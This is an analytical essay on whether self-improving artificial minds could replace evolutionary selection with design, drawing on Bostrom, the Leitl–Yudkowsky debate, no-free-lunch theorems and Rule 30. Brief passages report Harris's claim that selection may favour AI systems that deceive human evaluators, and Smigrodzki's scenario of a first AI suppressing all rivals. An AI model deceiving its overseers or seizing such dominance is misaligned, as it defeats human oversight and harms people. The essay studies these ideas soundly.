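# Computational irreducibility and the limits of foresight as arguments against replacing selection with design

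## The argument that design cannot replace selection

The claim that design cannot replace selection is part of a dispute about how a civilization of artificial minds would improve itself. Some writers hold that such minds could stop evolving because they would understand themselves well enough to work out each improvement before building it. Others reply that no mind, however intelligent, can predict that well. It would have to try different versions of itself and keep the ones that worked, which these writers consider a form of evolution. They draw on several results about the limits of prediction. One is computational irreducibility, the property of a process whose outcome nobody can compute in substantially fewer steps than the process itself takes. Others are chaos, the exponential growth of small differences in a system's starting state, and the no-free-lunch theorems about search.

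### Selection and design

The usual definition of selection comes from *The Units of Selection* (1970), in which the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced Darwin's theory to three conditions. Individuals in a population differ from one another (variation). Different kinds of individual survive and reproduce at different rates (differential fitness). Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to later generations (heredity). While all three hold, the population will change.

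These three conditions can be met without genes, scarcity or life. Cultural inheritance would do as well as genes. If two strains of bacteria grow in more broth than they can use, and one divides faster, its share of the population still rises. Lewontin describes experiments in which Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues used an enzyme to copy strands of RNA in a test tube. In the presence of a chemical that slows copying, the ordinary RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant mutant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, if the two started in equal numbers and had unlimited supplies, the mutant would outnumber the ordinary RNA by about 40,000 to one after an hour. Computer programs that copy themselves, or that people copy, can also meet the conditions.

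There is a simple formula for the speed of the process. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version of a theorem that the statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Let $f$ be an individual's fitness, here the number of copies it leaves, and $\bar f$ the average over the population. If copying is exact, then from one generation to the next

$$\Delta \bar f = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)}{\bar f}.$$

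Suppose half the population leave one copy each and the other half leave three. The average number of copies is 2 and the variance is 1, so the average in the next generation is 2.5. Once everyone leaves the same number, the variance is zero and the average stops rising. Selection uses up variation, so it can continue only if something supplies more. In biology the source is mostly random mutation, while in Harris's model of AI systems that write their own successors, it is the systems' own design work.

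Design, in the sense that matters here, means choosing a variant because a model of the world predicts that it will work. A town that needs a bridge can hire an engineer, who calculates the loads, compares several plans on paper and builds one. A town with no engineer can build ten different bridges, wait for floods and heavy carts, and keep those that still stand. The engineer relies on foresight, the ability to predict how a variant will perform before anyone tries it. The other town needs no theory of bridges at all, though it does need the money for ten of them and a tolerance for collapses. (The contrast is a little too clean. The engineer's figures for the strength of steel exist because somebody once pulled steel bars apart.)

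The second town has variation, and some bridges survive because of how they differ, but there is no heredity until somebody copies the survivors. The economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, distinguish two kinds of selection on this basis. In "subset selection", the survivors remain without being copied, so each round leaves fewer variants than the last and the process eventually halts. In "generative selection", the survivors are copied imperfectly, which creates new variation, so the process can continue indefinitely. The ten bridges and the flood are an example of subset selection. It would be generative selection if each generation of masons imitated the bridges still standing, with small departures.

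Neither kind of selection has to improve anything. Hodgson and Knudsen point out that a dictator who eliminated the most efficient firms would still be selecting. Selection can also involve deliberate choice. In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich (2025) observe that Lewontin's three conditions don't specify why some variants reproduce more than others, so the conditions cover both domestication and selection in the wild. Selection is controlled when a cattle breeder sets the criterion and decides which animals have calves. In the wild it is autonomous, because variants spread by their own success at surviving and copying themselves, without anyone's purpose deciding the outcome.

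### Why anyone would want selection to end

The best-known case for taking charge of evolution is *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom argues against the assumption that evolution will go on producing things worth having because it has produced minds and culture. His main examples involve uploads, which are human minds running as software. An upload could copy itself almost at once, and a population of them might double in days or less, so selection among them would be fast.

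In one of Bostrom's scenarios, uploads find it cheaper to buy in their abilities than to keep them. They rent modules for arithmetic, then language, then decision-making. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking are less efficient, so competitors displace them. The resulting economy could be intricate and enormously productive but contain nobody who is conscious. In the other scenario, the workers stay conscious but do nothing except work, because play, art and friendship no longer help anyone to compete. Bostrom claims only that we have no good grounds for confidence that these outcomes won't happen.

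He sees only two remedies. A civilization could prevent the unwanted variants from arising, or it could change the fitness function, meaning the conditions that determine which variants thrive.

Bostrom concludes that preventing new variants from arising can play at most a supporting role. Error-correcting codes can make copying almost perfectly reliable, an upload can check that its copy is identical before running it, and engineers could encrypt the plans of a self-replicating machine so that any random change would wreck it. But copying errors are only one source of novelty. Minds also change when they share modules, acquire new capacities, learn or mature. Bostrom thinks it "dubious" that even an advanced form of life could predict and avoid the emergent effects of these changes in individuals and communities. To be safe, it might have to ban personal experimentation and social change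 altogether, and he regards such a static world as undesirable in itself. Moreover, some people alive today would gladly copy themselves without limit and give up leisure to do it, so the kind of variant that prevention is meant to stop already exists.

Bostrom's doubt about prediction is the passage that matters most for the dispute over design, and it is a judgement for which he offers no theorem or measurement. He says only that the effects "may not be fully predictable", which is much weaker than saying that advanced minds could not predict them at all.

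The remaining option is to change the fitness function. A government could tax the outsourcing of mental functions and subsidize minds of the kind we value, so that those minds keep a niche in which they do well. This would be a form of controlled selection, because variation and heredity would continue and only the criterion would change. Bostrom is therefore proposing to design the conditions under which selection operates rather than to replace selection with design.

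Bostrom thinks this requires a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level. A local power that taxed its most productive members would lose ground to rivals that did not, and selection would then act among the powers. A singleton, which has no rivals, might be a democratic world government, a superintelligent machine, or even a widely shared moral code that included the means of its own enforcement. Bostrom adds that it need not forbid novelty and experimentation, since it could step in later if some development turned malignant. In a footnote he suggests a similar safeguard for individuals, in which an upload, before altering itself, could give an unaltered copy the authority to reverse the change. Both safeguards allow for the fact that some things can be learned only by trying them, but they work only if the overseer notices the trouble while it can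 still act. Bostrom also grants that a singleton could become an oppressive regime that is global and permanent.

The worry has since moved from uploads to AI systems. In 2026 the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels warned of "evolvable AI". Rana and Singh (2026), in the letter *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, say the three distinguished "breeder" settings, under human control, from open "ecosystem" settings. The philosopher Maarten Boudry answered that the three overstated how near the danger was, though he agreed that uncontrolled evolution would be a grave threat. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, reply that even breeding can go wrong, because breeders judge a complex system by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour can miss rare catastrophic failures. Harris similarly argues that if deceiving the human evaluators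 makes a system more likely to reproduce, the process will favour deception along with ability.

### Leitl and Yudkowsky

A more radical hope, that intelligence would make evolution obsolete, came up in late 1998 on the Extropians mailing list, an email forum for people who expected technology to transform the human condition. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later prominent for his writing on the dangers of AI, had suggested that sufficiently intelligent beings would converge on the same goals. Eugene Leitl asked whether he meant that evolution would not exist after the Singularity, the expected moment when machine intelligence overtakes human intelligence. Yudkowsky answered by listing what he took to be each side's assumptions, so the summary of Leitl's position is in an opponent's words.

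Leitl thought the future would contain many competing entities with conflicting goals. He believed evolution was the best way to create robust and efficient processes in the vast majority of cases. He considered intelligent design inherently fragile, however intelligent the designer, because the failure of any one part destroys the whole.

Yudkowsky rejected this argument. He claimed that goals would converge, so there would be no competition. He described evolution as a blind search, the best method available without intelligence, and said superintelligences could "walk all over" it. He granted that human designs are fragile, but he blamed human limits that a superintelligence would not share. In his view, people build long chains of parts with no tolerance for faults because they think slowly and attend to one thing at a time.

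Leitl pointed to a word-recognition circuit that an evolutionary program had produced on a reconfigurable chip. Its tangle of feedback loops exploited physical effects in the silicon that no human designer would have used. Yudkowsky agreed that the example counted against human engineers. He compared their work to Lego, orderly overall but locally weak, and the evolved circuit to an arch of tightly packed wood splinters, stronger than Lego in every part but built upside down. He thought real intelligent design would get both the parts and the overall plan right. But nobody in 1998 had an example of such design to examine, so the evidence showed that evolution could beat human engineers at a small task, but not whether it could beat superhuman ones.

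Leitl and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a civilization of identical minds would be stable. Leitl expected that a mutant would eventually arise and spread rapidly through the whole population. Yudkowsky replied that the complexity of such accidental attackers would grow only as the logarithm of the available computing power, so modest defences would suffice. He gave no derivation, and he set aside deliberate attacks because he did not expect goals to conflict. Much of his case depended on that expectation, which he later abandoned.

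Foresight came up only briefly. Leitl asked why Yudkowsky thought he could predict any details of a Singularity. Yudkowsky answered that one can suppose a best solution exists without knowing what it is. This is true, but a mind that has to build the solution does need to know what it is.

In a later post, *RE: Singularity?*, Leitl (1999) predicted that "human-coded AI will never become relevant". Leitl (2000), in *Re: SITE: Coding a Transhuman AI 2.0a*, argued that evolutionary algorithms applied to their own description are the only all-purpose method known to work, since Darwinian evolution produced human intelligence. He admitted that artificial versions did not yet scale to complex tasks. Sandberg (2000), in *Re: "Cybernetic Totalism?"*, granted that evolved code would not be brittle but asked how good it would be. Leitl's argument also has a gap, because the fact that evolution produced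 intelligence, working across a whole planet for a few billion years, does not show that no other method can. His forecast about hand-coded AI has held up fairly well, but the neural networks that overtook hand-coded AI learned mainly by step-by-step numerical adjustment, which is neither hand-coding nor Darwinian evolution.

Leitl was still arguing on the same forum in 2013 that Darwinian systems are not brittle and that a brittle strain eventually destroys itself. Smigrodzki (2013), in *Echoes of the Invincible*, agreed that an evolving system would probably beat a rigid one if the two started out roughly equal, but argued that an advanced AI that arrived first need not allow an equal start. If he is right, such an AI could last as long as the stars without evolving, by watching every planet where life might arise and reducing any rivals to microbes, with an asteroid every few hundred million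 years if necessary.

### The argument in steps

Smigrodzki's scenario shows that much of Leitl's case depends on competitors, and that part would fail if a singleton eliminated them. The argument from foresight does not depend on competitors, because even a mind with no rivals may be unable to tell which of its own plans will work.

1. To improve reliably, a mind must know which variants work better than what it already has.
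2. Foresight cannot supply that knowledge.
3. So the mind must try variants.
4. Trying variants and keeping the best is selection.
5. So design cannot replace selection.

The opening premise is conceptual, and nearly true by definition if "reliably" rules out luck. Harris's model illustrates what denying it would involve. In it, each program in a line designs exactly one successor, so there is nothing to select among, and fitness along the line can do anything, including fall towards zero. The model doesn't specify how skilful the designers are, so it shows only that such a fall is possible. If fitness has an upper limit, and every program has at least some fixed chance of producing a "locked" copy of itself, fitness instead converges on the highest value that the process can reach.

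The claim about foresight is partly mathematical and partly empirical. Mathematicians have proved theorems about search and about computations that have no shortcuts, but each theorem covers a stated class of problems. Whether the variants a civilization would care about fall into such a class is an empirical question. Bridges mostly seem not to, since engineers predict their behaviour well. A weaker version of the claim is that foresight fails only for some variants, in which case only those need a trial.

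The first two premises imply that variants must be tried, provided that prediction and trial are the only ways to find out how a variant performs. It is a mathematical question how many trials a good reasoner needs, and an empirical question whether a trial can take place inside a computer, where failure does little harm.

Equating trial with selection is a conceptual claim, and it is open to challenge. A mind that tests ten theories and discards nine has copied nothing, and one that revises a plan after seeing it fail has learned by trial and error, though there may be no population involved. Hodgson and Knudsen distinguish sharply between selection, which changes the make-up of a population while its members stay the same, and individual experimentation, which changes the members. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) makes a similar distinction for AI systems, between selection among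 existing variants and learned improvements that later systems inherit. Whether a process is Darwinian enough to count as selection is a matter of degree.

The conclusion follows if the premises hold and "selection" keeps one meaning throughout, but the meaning can easily shift. At most, the premises show that a mind must test variants and keep some of them, which a breeder does while deciding what gets copied. Bostrom feared autonomous selection, in which the variants' own success at spreading determines what gets copied. To show that autonomous selection is unavoidable, the argument would also need the premise that a mind that tests variants of itself cannot keep control of them.

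## What the no-free-lunch theorems prove about search

The no-free-lunch theorems provide the most general mathematical support for the claim that foresight cannot identify which variants will work. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proves the best known of these, which is that any two search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems. If that held for the problems a civilization actually meets, its cleverest engineer would do no better than someone choosing designs at random. Whether it does hold depends on what "all possible problems" covers.

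### The setting

Suppose there is a finite list of variants and a finite list of possible scores, and an objective function gives each variant one score. The searcher does not know the function and can only submit a variant and see its score, so researchers call the function a "black box". A search method is a rule for choosing the next variant based on all the scores so far.

Wolpert and Macready count only trials of new variants, so repeating a trial doesn't affect a method's result. They judge performance by the scores found, for instance the best score after $m$ trials, and ignore computing time between trials. Random search and hill climbing fit this description, as do evolutionary algorithms, which copy the better variants found so far with small changes. Branch and bound does not, because it discards whole families of variants by analysing partly built ones. An engineer who calculates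 the loads on a bridge is also using knowledge of its structure, not just the scores of earlier trials.

Let $Y(f,m,a)$ be the list of scores that method $a$ collects in $m$ trials on function $f$, and let $c$ be any rule that turns such a list into a measure of performance. Then for any two methods $a$ and $b$, and any level of performance $k$,

$$\#\{f : c(Y(f,m,a)) = k\} \;=\; \#\{f : c(Y(f,m,b)) = k\},$$

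where # counts functions. Whatever result $a$ achieves on a certain number of functions, $b$ achieves on equally many, though usually on different ones. Counting functions in this way amounts to a uniform average, in which every function is equally likely. One consequence is that a hill climber is no better at finding high scores than a method that always moves to its lowest-scoring neighbour.

### Sixteen functions on four points

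A case small enough to check by hand has four variants, A, B, C and D, each scored yes (it works) or no. A function assigns a score to every variant, so there are $2^4 = 16$ possible functions, from all no to all yes.

A search that tries A first succeeds immediately on 8 of the 16 functions. If A fails, 8 functions remain, and B, C and D each work on exactly 4 of them, so it makes no difference which is tried next. If that one also fails, 4 functions remain, and each of the two untried variants works on 2 of them. In any order, the first success comes at the first trial on 8 functions, at the second on 4, at the third on 2 and at the fourth on 1, and on one function it never comes. A rule that uses earlier results to choose the next variant, such as "if A works try B, otherwise try D", produces the same totals, because after any result each untried variant works on exactly half of the remaining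 functions.

The general proof uses the same counting argument. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give it in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* for $n$ inputs and $k$ possible outputs. After $m$ observations, $k^{n-m}$ functions still fit, and at any unobserved input exactly $k^{n-m-1}$ of them take each possible value. In their example, a function with 19 inputs and 19 possible outputs is observed to send 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. About 288 quintillion functions fit these observations, and they divide equally among the 19 possible values at 0, about 15 quintillion for each. Most people would guess that the function sends 0 to 0, but one of the functions that fit is a cubic formula (in arithmetic that wraps round at 19) that sends 0 to 9.

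### Half a million trials or thirty

If no method beats any other, how long does a search take? Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the average number of trials needed to find one of $n$ good variants among $N$ as

$$\frac{N+1}{n+1}.$$

A searcher with no foresight needs $(N+1)/(n+1)$ trials on average to find one of $n$ good variants among $N$. In the order the searcher tries them, the good variants divide the $N-n$ bad ones into $n+1$ stretches with an average length of $(N-n)/(n+1)$. The searcher gets through one stretch and then needs one more trial to reach a good variant. This takes 2.5 trials on average with one good variant among four, about 500,000 with one in a million, and about 1,000 with 999 in a million. Search without foresight therefore takes few trials when good variants are common.

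Now put the million variants on a line and suppose that the scores rise steadily to a single peak and then fall steadily, with no flat stretches. Try two points, about 38 and 62 per cent of the way along. If the right-hand point scores higher, the peak cannot lie to the left of the left-hand one, and the searcher can discard that whole 38 per cent. The surviving interval already contains a tested point in the right place for the next comparison, so each further trial costs one evaluation and again removes about 38 per cent of what is left. About 30 trials are enough to find the peak. (On a flat stretch two equal scores would give no hint which way to go, hence the condition.)

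If somebody shuffled the labels of the million points but kept the same scores, the average number of trials would go back up to 500,000. It had fallen to 30 because the searcher knew, before the first trial, that neighbouring points have related scores.

### Matching the method to the world

Wolpert and Macready express this dependence in a formula that matters more than the headline theorem. Let $P(f)$ be the probability that $f$ is the problem the searcher faces, and let $\Phi(a,f)$ be how well method $a$ does on it. The expected performance of the method is

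$$\sum_f P(f)\,\Phi(a,f).$$

A search method's expected performance is an inner product of two lists of numbers, which are multiplied entry by entry and added up. The first list gives how likely each problem is to occur in the world, and the second gives how well the method does on each problem. Neither list depends on the other. A method performs well when it gets good results on the problems that are likely to occur.

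Suppose exactly one of the four variants works, and it is D with probability 70 per cent and each of the others with probability 10 per cent. A searcher who begins with D needs 1.6 trials on average, while one who leaves D until last needs 3.4. If all four were equally likely, both would need 2.5. The first searcher does better here because its order of search suits these probabilities, not because it is better in general. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives a larger example, the travelling salesman problem of finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Researchers have worked on it for thousands of person-years, and Wolpert presumes that the resulting methods are matched to the sort of maps that interest them.

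Igel and Toussaint start from a sharpened version of the theorem, which states exactly when all methods tie. All methods perform equally over a set of equally likely functions if and only if the set is closed under permutation, meaning that shuffling the variants' labels always turns a function in the set into a function in the set. For example, among the 16 functions on four points, the four on which exactly one variant works form a closed set. Adding the function on which only A and B work makes the set no longer closed, because a shuffle could turn that function into the one on which only A and C work, which is missing.

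Closed sets are very rare. By Igel and Toussaint's formula, only 31 of the 65,535 non-empty sets of binary functions on four points are closed. On five points, only 63 of about 4.3 billion are. This rarity doesn't settle much on its own, since the sets of problems that arise in the world are not drawn at random, and the closed sets might be the ones that matter.

Igel and Toussaint raise that worry themselves, and their answer is more persuasive than the count. In most real problems some variants are neighbours of others, and there are limits on how neighbours' scores can compare. If neighbours' scores never differ by the greatest possible amount, the set is not closed, because some shuffle would put the best score next to the worst. The set is also not closed if the number of local minima (points that score lower than all their neighbours) is limited to less than the maximum possible. Igel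 and Toussaint also extend the result to functions that are not equally likely. All methods then tie only if functions that are shuffles of each other have the same probability, and a randomly chosen distribution meets that condition with probability zero.

So some methods are better than others for almost any realistic class of problems, though the result does not establish how much better. Igel and Toussaint call it a "Free Appetizer" rather than a free lunch.

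### Why structure alone does not pick a method

Wolpert accepts that the real world is not uniform but denies that this fact is enough to choose a search method. Another no-free-lunch theorem averages over all possible distributions $P(f)$ rather than over all functions, and the methods again tie, with any method's gains under some distributions offset by losses under the rest. Justifying a choice of method requires knowing what the structure is and building that knowledge into the method, not just knowing that some structure exists. *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction* (Wolpert, 2021) makes the same point about learning. Loosely speaking, for any two methods, as many priors favour the first as favour the second.

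Wolpert's most uncomfortable example comes from supervised learning, where the task is to estimate a whole function from a fixed set of examples. Given a uniform prior and a suitable measure of error, every learning method has the same expected error on inputs outside those examples. Wolpert imagines two scientists who share a list of favourite methods. One uses cross-validation, hiding part of the data and then adopting the method that best predicts the hidden part. The other runs the same test but adopts the method that does worst. Each scientist follows a fixed rule for turning data into predictions, so each counts as a learning method, and by the theorem both have the same expected error on unseen inputs.

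Nobody would choose anti-cross-validation, which picks the algorithm with the worst cross-validation score, over cross-validation. Wolpert concedes that it is hard even to construct a function on which anti-cross-validation does better. But he regards cross-validation as a formal version of the scientific method, and he says that nobody has managed to write down the prior that justifies it. The justification might instead lie in the size of its wins and losses. Even if two methods perform equally well on average, one could win by a wide margin on a few functions and lose by narrow margins on many. Wolpert speculates that cross-validation has an advantage of this sort, but he has no proof.

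The example is a problem for anyone who wants to use these theorems to argue for selection. A mind that tests its variants on today's tasks and promotes the winners is doing cross-validation. It assumes that the winners will keep winning, and the no-free-lunch theorems support that assumption no better than they support an engineer's calculation.

### The argument against design

The no-free-lunch theorems apply equally to selection and design, so they can't show that selection is superior. Wolpert and Macready explicitly include evolutionary algorithms among the methods covered. Averaged uniformly over all possible objective functions, these algorithms perform the same as random search, hill climbing, and a method that breeds from the worst variants.

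Ebtekar and colleagues work through a simple example of Darwinian evolution. Each creature in an infinite population has a function from the 19 inputs to the 19 outputs, and every possible function is equally common. Each day brings one input, and a creature survives only if its function returns that same number. After days with inputs 4, 8 and 11, all the survivors answer correctly on those three inputs. On the fourth day, with a new input, one in 19 survives, which is the fraction expected by chance, so three rounds of severe selection have not improved the population's performance on the new input.

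Under a uniform average, knowing one variant's score does not help predict any other's. TU Berlin's *No Free Lunch*, a set of lecture slides, states this condition explicitly. Suppose scores run from 1 to 100. The best of ten variants averages about 91, so trying several and keeping the best does help. But a slightly altered copy of that best variant averages about 50, the same as a variant picked at random. In Hodgson and Knudsen's terms, subset selection works as well as anything can in such a world, while generative selection has no advantage over fresh random draws. Lewontin's heredity condition fails as soon as a copy differs from its parent. Evolution by small modifications is therefore hopeless in this world, just as foresight is.

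Wolpert and Macready also proved a theorem for environments that keep changing. They let the objective function change after every trial and average over all the ways it could change, excluding those that merge different functions into one. After the first trial, all methods, including selection, again perform equally well on average.

William Dembski, who argues that an intelligent designer made living things, took the opposite position and presented the theorems as proof that Darwinian evolution is impossible. *The No Free Lunch Theorems and Their Applications to Evolutionary Algorithms* (Perakh, 2003) discusses Dembski's book and a critique of it by the biologist H. Allen Orr. If the theorems showed that design cannot work, the same reasoning would show that evolution cannot work either, yet evolution has produced living organisms.

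If the no-free-lunch theorems ruled out general intelligence, they would also rule out human success. The AI researcher François Chollet used the no-free-lunch theorem in 2017 to argue that general intelligence does not exist. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), which Yudkowsky wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, answers that the human brain outperforms other primate brains across a huge range of environments, including many that natural selection never prepared it for. People can function on the Moon because it has enough in common with the Earth for past experience to remain a guide. They would do badly in a universe whose future bore no compact relation to its past. The explanatory sites Arbital, in *No-Free-Lunch theorems are often irrelevant*, and AISafety.info also reply that a mind needs to work in only one universe, and that this one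 is highly ordered.

*The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies* compares the uniform average to a function generated by rolling a die once for each input. No intelligence could predict the next roll, but making plans and inventing technology are not like predicting dice. The theorem permits the single AI that the essay imagines, which is made up of an entire research community that thinks a thousand times faster than ours and clones its members at will.

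These replies refute the claim that the theorems rule out a powerful designer, but they do not show that any particular designer knows enough about the world to predict its next design. Wolpert's objection still holds on that point.

Majumdar's *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) formalizes a claim related to Chollet's, that "general learning" and artificial general intelligence have no meaning until somebody specifies a distribution of tasks. One theorem considers a finite list of tasks and an adversary who chooses how often each one comes up. An agent's lowest possible average score is then its score on its worst task, because the adversary can make that task come up every time. This is correct, but it is equally true of every human being and every evolving population, and it doesn't limit how well an agent can do on the tasks it will actually meet.

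Majumdar also claims that arbitrarily small shifts in the distribution of tasks can destroy an agent's generality, but the proof uses a larger shift. If the definition lets an agent fail on 5 per cent of tasks, the proof moves more than 5 per cent of the probability to a task that the agent fails. A shift of little more than 1 per cent is enough for an agent that already fails on 4 per cent, but an arbitrarily small shift is enough only for an agent already at the 5 per cent limit.

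A defender of the argument could object that this relies too heavily on the uniform average, because some no-free-lunch results don't use one. *Absolutely No Free Lunches!* (Belot, 2020) proves several. In the simplest, a learner sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and tries to predict the next. It succeeds if, from some point on, it is always right. Any method succeeds on only a countable set of sequences, which is no larger than the set of whole numbers, and fails on an uncountable set, which is larger. Every method also has what Belot calls an evil twin, which always predicts the opposite digit and so never succeeds on a sequence where the original method does.

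Belot also considers the case in which both the learner and the sequence follow rules that a computer could carry out. Failures still predominate, in a more technical sense, so assuming that our universe is orderly doesn't remove the problem. An old argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam shows that there is no best learner either. For any predicting machine, we can construct a regular sequence that it fails to predict, and then build a second machine that handles this sequence as well as everything the first could handle. A population evolving under computable rules is also a predicting machine in this sense, so Belot's results show that no method is universal, whether it works by reasoning or by selection.

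### Coevolutionary free lunches

The equality fails in one competitive setting, which might seem to give selection the advantage it needs. Wolpert and Macready's *Coevolutionary Free Lunches* studies self-play, in which players train against one another to produce a champion, who then meets an opponent outside their control. The champion's score is the payoff it is guaranteed even if the opponent finds the best reply. Even on a uniform average over all possible games, some ways of producing a champion score better than others.

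Their example has two moves, two replies to each, and payoffs of ½ or 1, which gives 16 possible games. Before any practice, each move's guaranteed payoff averages 5/8 across these games. If practice then shows a payoff of ½ for one reply to the first move and 1 for one reply to the second, the first move can guarantee only ½, whatever the other reply's payoff. The second guarantees either ½ or 1, depending on the untried reply, so its guaranteed payoff averages ¾. A rule that chooses the second move therefore beats one that chooses the first, on average over all the games consistent with the evidence.

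In ordinary search, a trial reveals the whole score of one variant and nothing about the others. Here each trial reveals part of a score, because a move's score is the lowest of several payoffs. One low payoff caps the score, so searchers can stop investigating a move once they know it is worse than another. A design is tested in this way if it has to withstand the most damaging attack, such as the mutant that Leitl thought would eventually sweep through a population of identical minds.

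But a single planner could also gain this advantage by drawing the right inference from the practice games. Wolpert and Macready build their better rule by calculating expected payoffs, which is closer to what this report calls design than to selection. They add that the coevolution typical of biology produces no champion for a final contest, and that the original equality still holds in that case as long as the populations never return to exactly the same state.

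### Where the knowledge comes from

The remaining part of the argument is about where the ability to search well comes from. A mind that searches better than chance must already know something about how its world is structured, or at least have a bias that happens to suit it, and the theorems require that this knowledge or bias come from somewhere.

A learner's bias cannot all come from experience. Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies to learning how to learn. If each whole problem that a learner has solved is treated as a single observation, the next problem can still be anything, and every possibility is equally represented among the sequences of problems that fit the record. They suggest that physics supplied the initial bias for life on Earth. Molecules fall into simple arrangements more often than complicated ones, so the first population was never a uniform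 sample of all possible functions. Evolution could build on that bias, and genes, upbringing, culture and libraries have since added to what each new learner starts with.

Ebtekar and colleagues propose a formal ideal for a learner with such a stock. It is a version of Solomonoff induction, a method that considers every program that might have produced the data and gives shorter programs more weight. In this version, the programs can use everything the observer already has access to. They prove that another predictor can outperform this ideal only to the extent that its own code contains extra information about the data, up to a constant that does not depend on the data. No computer can carry out the method exactly, but they cite preliminary evidence that modern neural networks are biased towards simple programs in a similar way.

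They call this the only known answer to the problem of learning how to learn. Wolpert had already dismissed earlier attempts of this kind as the choice of one more prior, which does not refute the theorems. Ebtekar and colleagues partly agree, since any prior counts as a preference for simplicity in *some* language. But they reply that it doesn't matter if a learner does worse than predictors it had no means of finding. That seems a reasonable standard for a mind in the world, although it does not help solve the philosophical problem of induction.

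Unlike the 19-number population, an artificial mind that set out to redesign itself would inherit the measurements, theories and failures that people have recorded. It could predict how new designs would perform to the extent that those records allowed. Beyond that, it would need new information, and the number of tests required would depend on how good its prior was.

According to Ebtekar and colleagues, a learner with only the knowledge of 1960 would today lack information about trends in art, culture and politics that are unpredictable even in principle, and readings from instruments that did not yet exist, such as modern telescopes. But they suggest that with unlimited computation to search for good predictors, perhaps even Plato could have discovered the transformer, the neural network design behind today's language models. If they are right, a mind with enough computing power could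 find some improvements to minds without making any new observations. When it does need observations, they need not come from trials of rival minds, just as an engineer can test steel without building rival bridges.

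## Computational irreducibility and predictions without shortcuts

An artificial mind could read its successors' code, so it would know much more about them than the searcher in the no-free-lunch theorems, which knows nothing about the function it is searching. But a designer can know every rule that a system follows and still not know what the system will do. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has argued since the 1980s that many systems allow no shortcut from the rules to the outcome. If the variants of a mind are like this, the mind can find out how they perform only by running them or by doing about as much computation as they do.

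### Rule 30 by hand

Wolfram's main examples are elementary cellular automata, which anyone can run on squared paper. Colour some squares in the top row black and leave the rest white. Then fill in the next row, giving each square a colour that depends only on three squares in the row above: the one directly overhead and its two neighbours. Three squares can form eight patterns, and a rule specifies a colour for each pattern, so there are $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. With 1 for black and 0 for white, this is rule 30:

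| Squares above | 111 | 110 | 101 | 100 | 011 | 010 | 001 | 000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New square | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

(The name comes from reading the bottom line as a binary number, since 00011110 is 30.) Starting from a single black square, the first rows are:

```
row 0          1
row 1         111
row 2        11001
row 3       1101111
row 4      110010001
row 5     11011110111
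```

The middle square of row 2 is white, for example, because the three squares above it are all black, and the pattern 111 produces 0. The middle column, read downwards, begins 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. According to Wolfram · Collatz · Mahler's *Rule 30*, an explanatory web page, the column passes the standard tests of randomness, and Mathematica used the rule for many years to generate random integers. As Zenil, Soler-Toscano and Joosten (2011) point out in *Empirical Encounters with Computational Irreducibility and Unpredictability*, nobody knows a shortcut for finding the colour of an arbitrary square. Running the rule to row $n$ means filling in about $n^2$ squares, or about a trillion for row one million.

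The size of a bacterial colony that doubles every generation is easy to predict. *Setting the Demons Loose* (Tabatabaei Ghomi, 2022) compares three ways of calculating it. The slowest program adds one for every bacterium that divides, which takes 1,048,575 additions to cover 20 generations starting from one bacterium. A better program doubles the total 20 times. The best program skips the intermediate generations and computes $2^{20}$ directly. Four squarings turn 2 into 65,536, and multiplying that by 16 gives 1,048,576. For 40 generations, it needs only one more squaring.

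Some cellular automata have shortcuts too, including some that produce intricate patterns. In rule 60, a new square is black if exactly one of the square above it and that square's left-hand neighbour is black. Starting from a single black square, this produces Pascal's triangle, with the odd numbers in black and the even numbers in white. By a nineteenth-century theorem of Édouard Lucas, which Nersissian (2026) uses throughout *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135*, the square $k$ places from the left edge of row $n$ is black exactly when the binary form of $n$ has a 1 in every position where the binary form of $k$ does. Comparing 20 binary digits is therefore enough to show that, in row one million, the square 64 places in is black, or that the square 65 places in is white.

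### Wolfram's thesis

Wolfram thinks that systems with shortcuts are the exception. He says three centuries of success with mathematical formulas have made such systems seem typical, because scientists concentrated on the systems where formulas work. His argument rests on the Principle of Computational Equivalence, his claim that all systems whose behaviour is not obviously simple can carry out equally sophisticated computations, whether they are brains, computers, weather systems or rows of coloured squares. To jump ahead of such a system, a predictor would have to be more sophisticated than it, which the principle rules out. In *Can AI Solve Science?*, Wolfram applies this to both AI and human scientists and concludes that neither will ever "solve" science completely.

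This inference has a gap, because two systems can be capable of the same computations even if one needs far fewer steps. For example, the slow and fast ways of counting bacteria are both programs for the same computer. So even if the principle is true, it does not rule out a faster route.

Wolfram holds that every irreducible system still contains infinitely many "pockets" of reducibility, features that are easy to predict, and that scientists and inventors make progress by finding them. In Rule 30, one such feature is the next-to-last square at the right-hand end of each row, which is black in odd rows and white in even ones, so in row one million it is white. The three squares above it are the next-to-last square of the previous row, the black square at that row's end, and a white square outside the triangle. Because the second is black and the third is white, the rule reverses the colour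 of the first.

Every diagonal line of squares parallel to an edge of the triangle eventually repeats in this way. But Nersissian proves that the cycle on the $m$th diagonal from the right-hand edge is at least $\lfloor m/2 \rfloor + 1$ rows long, so the cycles grow without limit. The middle column crosses diagonals farther and farther from the edges as it descends, and these results do not determine how it behaves.

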